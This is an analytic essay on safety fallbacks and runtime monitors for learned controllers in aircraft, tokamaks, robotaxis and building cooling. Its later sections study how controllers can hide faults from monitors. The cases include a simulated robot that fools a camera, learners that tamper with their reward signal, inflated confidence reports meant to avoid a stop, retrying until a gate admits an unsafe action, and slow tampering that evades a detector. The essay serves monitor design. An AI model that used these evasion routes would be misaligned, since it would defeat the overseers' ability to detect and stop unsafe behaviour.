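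Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for about 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. A count of saves alone cannot confirm the 98% estimate, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

The count of pilots saved also leaves out unnecessary recoveries. Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when it has to. In 2016, when the count was four pilots, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that test crews were still checking fixes for problems found in the field.

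Auto GCAS is good evidence that an automatic fallback can work in service for years, on hundreds of aircraft, without any action by the pilot. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because it has protected human pilots from only one danger and, according to AFRL, relies on GPS and a stored map of the terrain. A kitchen robot has no comparable map of everything it could damage.

### Plasma control in tokamaks

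A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it is electrically charged. Researchers must keep the plasma in the right shape and away from the walls. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so people cannot correct them by hand. People can still set limits before a pulse and study the record afterwards.

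In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to send commands 10,000 times a second to the 19 control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller first formed the plasma, and the network took over at a set time. Tokamaks normally have separate systems that protect their coils and power supplies, and these stay in place whichever program shapes the plasma.

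The follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), addressed weaknesses of the first controllers, including limited accuracy and slow training. It reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and training time cut to a third or less. It also reports new experiments on the TCV tokamak that support the simulated results.

The 2025 work brought the method to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The usual controllers first calculate the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then decide how to correct it. Like an end-to-end driving network, the learned controller maps measurements directly to commands, so it produces no intermediate result to check. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that also outputs the shape it infers, which provides something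 similar to check. As with the written reasoning of driving models, a reader still needs evidence that the commands depend on this output.

Sorokin and colleagues also designed the controller to keep working when some sensors fail. In simulation, its mean error was 2.01 cm on a shape it had not trained on. On DIII-D itself, they showed only qualitatively that it could follow changing shapes.

Learned control has not yet replaced the standard methods. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) tested another neural-network method on TCV, but still leaves routine operation to future work. The main results in this line of research concern the accuracy of the plasma's shape and do not show how often a separate protection system had to end a pulse.

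### Waymo's checking layer and its recalls

A Waymo robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, unlike the cars in most takeover studies. The validation layer described earlier is its onboard fallback and automatically overrides steering or braking commands, according to ArenaEV.

In December 2025, Waymo claimed more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, after well over 100 million miles without a driver. By August 2026, it had passed 200 million miles, far more than any other learned controller described here, but still too few for a firm comparison of deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over 200 million miles. Some independent transport researchers also doubt the broader claim that today's self-driving cars crash less than people do. Even if Waymo's figure is right, it covers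 the whole system, including the choice of roads and the remote staff, so it doesn't measure how much the validation layer contributes.

Recalls give another view. Waymo filed at least three in 2026 that involved cars driving where they should not have gone:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but drove in | Tighter weather limits and changes to maps |
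| June | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times | No freeway driving |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | No freeway driving |

The May figures come from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the June figures from Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), and the November figures from Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026). Hale writes for a small outlet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles for November, but that number matches the June figure and may have been carried over from it.

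Waymo's flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April, in which an empty car entered a flooded lane. International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) cites a letter from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, saying that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but still let it drive in. The fault was in how the software responded to the hazard it had detected, because it only slowed for deep water on a faster road when it should have stopped.

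In the work-zone cases, the cars may have failed to recognize the closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past signs marking closed ramps. A path into a closed lane can satisfy every limit on speed, distance and braking, so a checker rejects it only if it also has data showing that the lane is closed.

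The public accounts do not explain what the validation layer did in any of these incidents, but it did not keep the cars out of floodwater. Restricting where the whole fleet could drive worked fastest. Every car ran the same software, so regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the flood defect, and Waymo could send all of them an interim update on the day of the incident.

Waymo's cars later returned to freeways after the restriction, but in November, according to The Machine Record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame three times and had once tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed its second recall for closed lanes within six months and reported no collisions or injuries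 from the problem. The second recall suggests that the first remedy was incomplete, although the two may cover somewhat different situations.

None of this contradicts Waymo's injury figures, because a fleet can have few serious crashes and still make errors that few human drivers would make. The counts of 13 and 11 entries can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars approached.

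In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. That would have removed almost nine-tenths of its kinetic energy before any remote assistant could have responded. The incident led to an investigation.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its remote assistance programme and its safety case programme, which Waymo uses to argue that its cars are safe enough. An audit can confirm that a company has sound procedures and follows them, but it does not measure how often the validation layer acts. The 2026 recalls all came after this audit.

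Learned robot policies have no recall system like the one for cars. Most public evidence on the monitors for these policies comes from laboratory trials, such as the one by Liu and colleagues.

### How often the fallbacks acted, and who checked

| Case | How often the fallback acted | What the operator or developer published | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Unknown | Mechanisms and savings | None reported |
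| BCOOLER | At least once | Trial results, without a count of exits | Trane, as a partner in the trials |
| X-62A dogfights | Safety pilots never; automatic protections unknown | Number of flights; outcomes classified | None reported outside the project |
| Safety filter on the X-62A | In tests designed to trigger it | Flight data, including overshoots | Air Force test school, as a partner |
| Auto GCAS | 11 or 12 aircraft saved; about 1,600 test recoveries | Saves, without unnecessary or failed recoveries | A congressional report commended it, according to AFRL |
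| Learned tokamak control | Unknown | Mainly accuracy of the plasma's shape | Staff of the research facilities, as partners |
| Waymo | Unknown for the validation layer | Injury comparison and a description of the layer | TÜV SÜD, NHTSA and California's regulator |

The two automatic fallbacks with the best records, Auto GCAS and the X-62A's safety filter, both supervised human pilots. For the learned controllers, the only clear count is of safety pilot takeovers, which was zero.

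The number of interventions alone is hard to interpret. If a fallback never acts, the controller may be very good, or the monitor may be missing its mistakes. If it acts every day, the controller may be poor or the limits too tight, as some of BCOOLER's were. To tell these cases apart, readers would need operators to publish the hours or miles of operation, the number of interventions, how many of them later review found necessary, and how many dangerous situations the fallback missed. It is hard to rely on the operator's monitor alone for the last number, because the flooded road and closed lanes in Waymo's recalls would not have appeared in any count of successful interventions.

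## How can a controller affect the signals used to watch it?

A controller can also cause a monitor to miss a danger. Its commands change the plant, which changes the measurements, and the monitor relies on those measurements alone. Even a controller that follows a simple hand-written rule can hide a fault this way. Training adds further ways for a controller to hide faults, because it favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because a measurement is wrong.

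### A controller that removes the evidence of a fault

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at 2.0 m by adjusting an inlet valve, and an alarm should sound if the level passes 2.2 m. Both rely on the same level sensor, which drifts over several weeks until it reads 0.3 m too low. Each time the reading falls slightly below 2.0 m, the controller opens the valve a little further until the reading recovers. The reading is still 2.0 m when the water has risen to 2.3 m. The alarm does not sound, because the sensor would not read 2.2 m until the water reached 2.5 m.

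In symbols, the sensor shows y = x + f, where x is the true level and f is the sensor's error. A controller that keeps correcting until no measured error remains settles only when y equals the target r, so the true level ends up at

x = r − f.

With r = 2.0 m and f = −0.3 m, the controller raises the water to 2.3 m, which brings the display back to 2.0 m. If the valve had stayed where it was, the water would have remained at 2.0 m and the display would have dropped to 1.7 m, where an operator might have noticed the error.

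Other signals may still reveal the fault. If the tank drains through an opening at the bottom, the outflow grows with the square root of the level. The outflow at 2.3 m is about 7% higher than at 2.0 m, so the controller has to let in about 7% more water. A monitor that compares the valve position with the displayed level would detect that the valve is open too far for a level of 2.0 m.

If a pump removes water at a constant rate instead, the valve returns to its old position. The only remaining evidence is the extra water that entered during the drift, which is 3 m³ for a tank with a floor area of 10 m². Flow meters on the inlet and outlet could reveal a surplus that size if the fault were sudden. But with 20 litres per second passing through the tank, a 1% error in one meter adds up to 3 m³ in about four hours, so the meters could not detect a drift that took weeks.

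*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same effect in a device that uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. When the current sensor began to read 2 A too high, the controller brought the reading back to its target, so the true current settled 2 A below the target. Hydrogen output is proportional to current, so the device would have produced less hydrogen than the reading indicated.

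Their program detected the error from the command. In steady operation, the true current is proportional to the command multiplied by the supply voltage. If the command has changed but the voltage has not, and the reading is still on target, the sensor is probably wrong. The program estimated the error and subtracted it from the reading, which returned the true current to its target. This also worked for an error of −4 A while the supply voltage varied. A real plant might be harder, because an ageing electrolyser could also change how much current a given command produces, and the program might mistake this for a sensor fault.

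Feedback hides damage to the plant as well as sensor errors. Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, note that feedback weakens a fault's effect and so makes it harder to detect. They tested three detection programs on a laboratory helicopter by pushing it sideways and placing weights on it. Each program compared the measurements with a model's predictions from the commands, and all three detected these faults.

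*Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from free flights of small four-rotor drones with conventional controllers and damaged propeller blades. With 10% blade damage, a drone followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently.

A damaged drone's rotor speeds showed the damage before its flight path did. Over 247 flights, Van Beers and colleagues measured how strongly each rotor-speed reading correlated with the next, because this correlation rises when a system takes longer to settle after small disturbances. The correlation was higher in a flight with 10% damage than in an undamaged flight 59% of the time, and 76% of the time with 15% damage (50% would mean no difference). A monitor that relied on single values to detect 10% damage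 would therefore raise many false alarms. The method also needs an undamaged drone for comparison, and it does not show how close the damaged one is to losing control.

The size of the commands can also determine whether a detector finds a fault. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) analyses a detector whose alarm threshold rises with the size of the command, because larger commands make the model's predictions less certain. Suppose the threshold for a command of size u is 0.1 + 0.05u, and a fault produces an error of 0.2 + 0.02u. At u = 1, the error is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.15, so the alarm sounds. At u = 5, the error is 0.30, which is below the threshold of 0.35, and the detector misses the fault. A controller trained to prefer large commands would therefore prevent the detector from finding this fault, even if its training had nothing to do with faults.

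### Meeting a limit as measured

BCOOLER, a learned controller that ran the cooling in a real building, adjusted to a sensor error. One of its limits required the chilled water to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C) according to a thermometer on the main supply. Each chiller also had its own thermometer. A conventional loop adjusts the chiller's compressor until the chiller's own reading matches the setpoint (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*).

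Luo and colleagues report that the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one. With a setpoint of 45°F, the water therefore measured 43°F at the main thermometer, colder than the limit required. BCOOLER learned to use a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements it discovered.

Whether it was an improvement depends on which thermometer was wrong. If it was the chiller's, the water was at 45°F and the building saved energy safely. If it was the main one, the water was at 47°F and exceeded the limit by 2°F, while the display showed that the limit was met. Luo and colleagues do not discuss the second possibility. Nothing led BCOOLER to treat the two cases differently, because in both a setpoint of 47°F uses less energy and gives a main reading of 45°F.

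Data from the project provide some evidence for the harmless explanation. The chillers' readings jumped sharply when someone recalibrated their thermometers, so at least some of those thermometers had been wrong. But even a harmless adjustment can cause trouble later. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F until BCOOLER adapted.

A controller that runs close to a limit can exceed it because of sensor errors, even if it has learned nothing about the sensors. Suppose the limit is 45°F in many buildings, and their main thermometers have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1°F. A cautious controller that holds the reading at 43°F lets the true temperature exceed the limit in about 2% of the buildings. A controller that saves energy by holding the reading at 45°F exceeds the limit in half of them, although every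 display shows a permitted temperature in both cases.

### Changing what a sensor sees

The controller may also be able to change how well a reading represents the plant. BCOOLER could choose a separate temperature for each chiller. Suppose two chillers feed a pipe equally, but the water has not fully mixed when it reaches the thermometer, and 70% of the water measured comes from the nearer chiller. If that chiller supplies water at 43°F and the other at 49°F, the thermometer reads 44.8°F, while the water in the pipe averages 46°F.

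Luo and colleagues report no such effect, but BCOOLER tried a promising alternative in about 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. If one of those trials had produced the effect, the next day's training data would have included an easy way to meet the limit.

Cameras are more exposed to this problem because a robot's movements constantly change what they show. An arm that reaches into a cupboard may hide the object it is holding, whether or not its controller was trained. Training becomes a concern when a hidden or misleading view earns the controller a higher score.

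In the best-known example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of short clips. A program learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

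The robot did not need to represent the people watching it. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, and moving the hand there is probably easier to learn than grasping. People preferred the clips that looked like grasping, and training made the behaviour in those clips more common.

There seems to be no published case of a physical robot that learned to block or move a camera for a higher score. The closest recent evidence is of a camera-based scoring model that rates the wrong action too highly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the cooling one) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that scores a robot's performance from eight camera frames and the instruction. They then tested the policy on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for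 each row of the table.

| Source of the reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened a wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the drawer's position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's score improved the success rate but also nearly tripled the number of wrong drawers. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have concluded that the training had worked. The two trained policies' wrong-drawer rates differed by about 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on the physical robot is uncertain. The same pattern appeared in simulation, over many more trials.

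Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. The ideal result of such training gives each possible run the probability

p_new ∝ p_old × exp(r/β),

where r is the run's score and β determines how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Suppose the starting policy opens the right drawer in 17% of runs, a wrong one in 14%, and neither in 69%, which is close to its record in simulation. Suppose also that opening either drawer scores 0.6, opening neither scores 0.2, and β is 0.5. The formula then gives 27% for the right drawer and 23% for a wrong one. Both become more common at the expense of runs in which the robot opens nothing.

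The team applied this reasoning to another task, in which a robot had to stack a particular cube, with a similar one nearby. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

Robometer would also have been a poor monitor for this task. Its developers recommend ending a run when its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of simulated drawer runs, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 73% of the successful runs and 89% of the runs that opened a wrong drawer.

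### Confidence and explanations from the controller itself

BCOOLER's safety margin depended on the spread between its networks' predictions, which it used to estimate its own uncertainty. This margin does not protect against a thermometer that always reads 2°F too low, because all the networks learned from that thermometer. If they predict 44.8°F with a spread of 0.1°F, the program accepts the setting, even though the water will reach 46.8°F.

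The spread should also shrink as the controller repeats a setting and collects more examples of it. After several weeks at 47°F, the networks would probably agree closely about the effects of that setpoint, whether or not the thermometer was right. A monitor that used this agreement to measure safety would rate the setpoint as increasingly safe even though the error stayed the same.

Training can also raise the reported confidence directly. Suppose a monitor stops a robot whenever its network reports less than 80% confidence, and every stop reduces the reward. If training can change the reported number, it will push the number up, because reporting 85% avoids the stop and carries no penalty. Written explanations have the same weakness when a judge rewards them, as noted earlier.

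So far, this argument rests on how training works, and there is little direct evidence from physical controllers. The driving experiments described earlier showed that a model's stated reason can differ from what determines its path, but not that pressure from a monitor caused the difference.

### Why more data from the same sensor may not help

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe many of these problems with one formula. In state s, the true reward is R(s), but the learner receives

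R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s describes what faulty sensors or software do to the reward in that state. In most states, C_s may change nothing. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out, because the robot receives the same false reward every time it returns to the shower.

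Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner cannot reliably solve this problem without some assumption about C. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any possible world, there is a second one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption cancels the change. The learner receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it earns 80 of 100 possible points of true reward in one, it earns 20 in the other. In the worst case, any learner therefore loses at least half as much as the worst possible learner.

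The two explanations for BCOOLER's thermometers are one such pair. A recent calibration record or a third thermometer could show which thermometer was wrong, but another year of the same readings would not.

The theorem covers every kind of corruption, but real thermometers fail in more limited ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider a milder case, in which the designers have ensured that the reward is correct in some states, such as those in the laboratory, and only a limited number of other states are corrupt. Even with further assumptions that make the task easier, a learner that weighs all the possibilities and maximises its expected true reward can do almost as badly as possible. Knowing that some readings may be false is not enough if the learner has no good way to find out which ones.

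### An experiment with a reward that the learner can move

Most simulators send the reward to the learner through a channel that the learner cannot alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that stores the training signal in objects the learner can move. The distance between two blocks represents a number, such as the latest reward, and the learner can change this number by pushing the blocks or carrying them away.

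To store a new number, the program moves the second block to the correct distance from the first block's original position. This corrects the error if the learner has moved the second block, but if the learner has moved the first, every later number is wrong too. Similarly, a stuck float in a real level gauge may come free, but a gauge remounted too high will keep giving false readings.

The learner's task was to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the learner stood on a sensor. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of learner behaved:

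| Signal stored in the blocks | What the learner did |
|---|---|
| Reward for the apples collected | Ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away |
| The action that a demonstrator would take | Collected apples and left the blocks alone |
| Advice on how good the latest action was | Collected apples, but picked up a block when it came close to one |

The learner trained on rewards gained far more from moving a block than from any apple. The learner trained on advice looked only one step ahead, so the blocks affected its choices only when it could reach them immediately. The imitator had no number to maximise. It could in theory have fixed its blocks in one place to make the demonstrator's actions easier to copy, but it did not.

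These observations come from one simple task in which the learner could reach the blocks. They cannot show how often a real robot would interfere with its sensors, but they are good evidence that the training method affects whether it does.

### When influencing a sensor pays

Researchers analyse such incentives with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly affects the second. Every useful controller affects its sensors by changing the plant. For example, cooling the water lowers the thermometer's reading. A harmful incentive requires a path of arrows that bypasses the quantity the sensor should measure. For the simulated hand, one such path goes from the hand's position to the camera's view to the score, without passing through whether the hand holds the object.

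Training or search can favour making a sensor less accurate only if the controller's commands can change the measurement error and the sensor's reading affects the objective being optimised.

| Controller | Can its commands change the measurement error? | Does the reading affect what it optimises? | Incentive to mislead the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tank controller | No | It optimises nothing | No |
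| Policy trained only on a simulator's true state | Possibly | No | No |
| Simulated hand scored from camera clips | Yes, by moving in front of the object | Yes | Yes |
| BCOOLER | Perhaps, through uneven mixing | Yes, through the limits | Possible |
| Controller that learns while a monitor can stop it | Depends on the sensors | Yes, if a stop costs reward | Possible, depending on the learning method |

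The drawer experiment fits the second row. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawer's position, errors involving the wrong drawer hardly increased, either in simulation or on the physical robot. As the first row shows, a controller can hide a fault even with no incentive to do so, as the tank controller does.

The last row means that adding a monitor can create a new incentive. If the monitor only writes to a log that nobody uses for training, its readings do not affect the reward. But once the monitor can stop the robot, a false reading that prevents a stop may increase the reward of a controller that trains with the monitor in place. As with the off switches described earlier, only some learning methods respond to this incentive.

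An incentive has an effect only if training or search finds a way to act on it. Kumar and colleagues expect this to be more likely when learners are more capable and when the task and the scoring equipment are close together. A robot that works in front of the camera that scores it changes the view all the time. If the computer that calculates its reward is in a separate room, the robot has little opportunity to alter that calculation.

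High-level commands also raise the risk. A policy that controls individual motors would have to find a long sequence of movements to turn a camera away, but a planner that issues instructions such as "clear the shelf" might do it with one instruction. Training only on data collected beforehand gives a controller less opportunity to learn this behavior, because it cannot affect those data. BCOOLER's daily retraining restored that opportunity, because each day's commands helped determine the next day's training data.

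In theory, a controller that can predict its monitor's verdicts might also evade the monitor deliberately, but this has not been observed in physical equipment. Intent would also be hard to establish. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish a learner that actively interferes with a signal from one that fails to keep it working. They measure the difference between the number stored in the blocks and the number the learner later receives, and compare it with the difference under another training method.

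## What makes a monitor's signals trustworthy?

If a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same readings, a monitor cannot tell them apart. It must risk either missing the danger or stopping a plant that is running safely. Better software does not help, because the readings don't contain the information it would need.

### A limit on every monitor

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a September preprint, express this choice as a formula. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. For any gate that has to decide about it,

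ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the highest probability with which the gate may permit something unsafe in the dangerous state, and β is the highest probability with which it may refuse the action in the safe state. The third term, δ, measures how well the readings separate the two states. It is the largest difference between the states in the probability of any event the gate could observe. It is 0 if the readings look the same in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

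In the dangerous state, the gate permits the action with probability at most ᾱ. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so this probability can be at most δ higher in the safe state. The gate therefore permits the action in the safe state with probability at most ᾱ + δ, and otherwise refuses it.

Suppose two thermometers on a chilled-water pipe, much like the pair in BCOOLER's building, read 45°F and 47°F, and the water may not exceed 45°F. The controller may keep its current setting if the first thermometer is right, but not if the second is. Both possibilities fit the same two readings, so δ = 0 and ᾱ + β must be at least 1. A gate that permits the setting in at most 1% of dangerous cases will therefore refuse it in at least 99% of safe ones.

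A third thermometer raises δ. If its random error has a standard deviation of 1°F, δ is about 0.68, and ᾱ + β can fall to 0.32. A gate that permits the setting whenever the third thermometer reads below 46°F achieves this, with an error rate of about 16% in each direction. Averaging four readings with independent errors cuts each rate to about 2%. But averaging will not remove any constant error in the third thermometer.

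Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely without finding out which state is true. Engineers can prove in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur. The gate can limit the controller to actions that are safe in both states, such as cooling the water by another 2°F, which uses some extra energy. If no such action exists, the gate can hand control to the fallback.

### When a controller can keep trying

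The preprint's other main result concerns gates that test proposals one at a time. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, and a controller whose proposals are all bad keeps submitting new ones until one passes. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of k bad proposals is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

The chance of getting past the gate is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. This can happen even if the controller isn't trying to get past the gate, because planners routinely propose something else after a refusal.

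How fast the risk grows depends on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate is right about all the proposals or wrong about all of them, the risk stays at 5%. If its errors never coincide, the risk reaches 50% after 10 proposals and 100% after 20.

A search has a similar effect even without retries. If 1,000 of BCOOLER's candidate settings would break a limit and the screening missed 5% of them, 50 would remain. The search would tend to pick one of those 50 if breaking the limit saves energy.

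Wan and colleagues' solution is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once. The gate first uses its measurements to compute which states the plant could be in. It then finds the actions that are safe in every one of those states, and executes a proposed action only if it is one of them.

Suppose the car from earlier is moving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its distance sensor reads 20 m with a standard error of 1 m. With 95% confidence, the wall is at least 18.4 m away. At that distance, the gate's filter formula from earlier requires the car to brake at 0.8 m/s² or more, whereas at exactly 20 m the car could hold its speed. If the controller then proposes fifty different accelerations, every one that passes the gate is safe unless the wall is closer than 18.4 m. The probability of that is 5%, regardless of the number of proposals.

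Even when the set is certified, risk adds up over time and across measurements. With 288 decisions a day, a 0.01% chance of error per decision allows up to a 2.9% chance of at least one error each day. Wan and colleagues point out that 13 independent quantities, each known with 95% confidence, are all within their ranges only 51% of the time. Engineers therefore need a confidence level that covers all the quantities together, and preferably the whole period of operation.

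With a certified set, a worse controller causes more refusals but does not increase the risk, even if it keeps trying. This depends on several assumptions:

- Every command passes through a single gate, with no other route to the actuators.
- Engineers have certified the fallback, and have shown in advance that permitted actions keep the plant within its limits and leave the fallback able to take over.
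- Nothing the controller reports, including high confidence, can add an unsafe action to the permitted set.
- The estimate of the plant's state is as reliable as claimed, whatever the controller does.

The last assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Wan and colleagues note that an estimate calibrated by conformal prediction under one controller may not be valid under another. The assumption also fails if the controller can change a sensor's error, for example by mixing water unevenly near a thermometer. The preprint contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how often real plants satisfy these conditions.

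### How many false sensors can a monitor tolerate?

Two sensors that measure the same quantity can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. With three, a monitor can reject a single false reading because the other two agree. In general, a monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q false ones, because with only 2q the false readings could agree and produce a tie. Sensors that share a cause of error can all go wrong together, so a single fault may produce as many false readings as the monitor can tolerate.

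Most plants have few identical sensors, but different measurements can check each other if equations link them. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026 preprint) applies a condition from earlier work by Fawzi and colleagues for tolerating q false measurement channels. If any 2q channels are ignored, the remaining ones must still determine the plant's state. This property is called 2q-sparse observability, and for identical sensors it means having the familiar 2q + 1. The number is 2q because the same readings could otherwise fit two different plant states, with q channels false in one case and a different q false in the other.

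Al-Eryani shows that a monitor needs only the quantity that the safety limit applies to, not the full state. He tested this on a model of a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts traffic between six cells arranged in a ring. Six of the monitor's eight channels were based on reports from phones, and the other two were counters inside the base stations.

| What the safety limit concerns | Corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate |
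|---|---|
| The load in each of the six cells | 1 |
| The load in one cell | 2 |
| The load in three alternate cells | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

Where corruption can occur also matters. A trusted channel is a measurement that neither the controller nor an outsider can alter. In this network, phones can influence their own reports but cannot forge a base station's counter. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel, whether corruption could occur anywhere or only in the six phone-based channels. With three counters, it could tolerate two corrupted channels if they might be anywhere. If only the phone-based channels could be corrupt, it could tolerate all six, because the three counters were enough to determine the state by themselves. Adding a fourth or fifth counter did not raise the limit for phone-based corruption above six.

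A few well-chosen trusted channels can therefore be more useful to a designer than many untrusted ones, but choosing them takes calculation. In the six-cell ring, two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated more corruption than two placed far apart, although Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this. Encryption can protect a message in transit, but it does not make the content true, so it does not make a channel trusted in this sense.

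When there are too few trusted channels, several states may fit the readings, and the monitor should consider all of them. In one simulated attack, a monitor that acted on a single matching state never intervened, while the true load rose to 53 times its limit. A monitor that intervened as soon as any matching state came too close to the limit kept the load below 60% of the limit. A simple least-squares estimate also intervened in time, so not every ordinary monitor would fail. However, an attacker can still force the monitor that considers every matching state to hand control to the fallback.

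A monitor that compares reports from several controllers still needs a trusted channel. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scored five programs by how well their reports agreed. It cut the score of a program that was simply wrong from 1.00 to 0.02. But when corrupted measurements misled the programs consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe set.

The exact counts are less certain than the general argument. They come from one small simulated network with a simplified linear model, no measurement noise, and a fixed set of corrupted channels. In a broader test of 32 simulated networks, a limit on total load raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels in 78% of them, but in none of the four arranged as chains. The count can also mislead when engineers estimate the model from data. With a model error of about 0.1%, the count was three instead of one, because the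 calculation counted barely detectable differences as detectable. Engineers should therefore also compare the size of those differences with the sensors' noise.

### Remedies and what they miss

Given these limits, engineers can either obtain measurements that distinguish safe states from dangerous ones or remove the controller's incentive to make the two look alike. The first five remedies below improve the evidence, and the last changes the incentive.

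| Remedy | What it does | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent instrument | Reveals errors in the ordinary sensors | Errors it shares with them, and anything that happens when it is absent | Equipment and upkeep |
| Physical balance check | Reveals readings that cannot all be true | Errors smaller than the combined error of the meters | Extra meters |
| Test signal | Reveals a sensor that no longer responds to the plant | A constant error | Small disturbances and wear |
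| Recalibration | Corrects constant errors | Errors that arise between visits | Labour and interruptions |
| Later audit | Reveals harm that no sensor recorded | Rare failures, if the sample is small | Staff time, and harm already done |
| Approval before the result | Weakens the incentive to distort the score | Consequences the approver did not foresee | Effort, and possibly performance |

### Instruments outside the controller's reach

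An independent instrument works best if the controller neither reads it nor is rewarded based on it. A controller that reads an instrument may compensate for the instrument's errors and so hide them, as the tank controller did. If the reward depends on the instrument, training can favour behaviour that produces false readings.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, showed that a monitor can become less reliable when its output is part of the reward. They trained a neural network to detect tampering in REALab, the simulated world in which a learner can move the blocks that store its training signal. When tested on a learner it had not seen before, the detector caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new learner with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended any episode in which the detector put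 the probability of tampering above 50%. The new learner still tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for learners trained without the detector. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector, by moving the blocks a little at a time.

The diesel emissions scandal is the best-known case in which an independent measurement exposed a controller that performed well only in tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable exhaust analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

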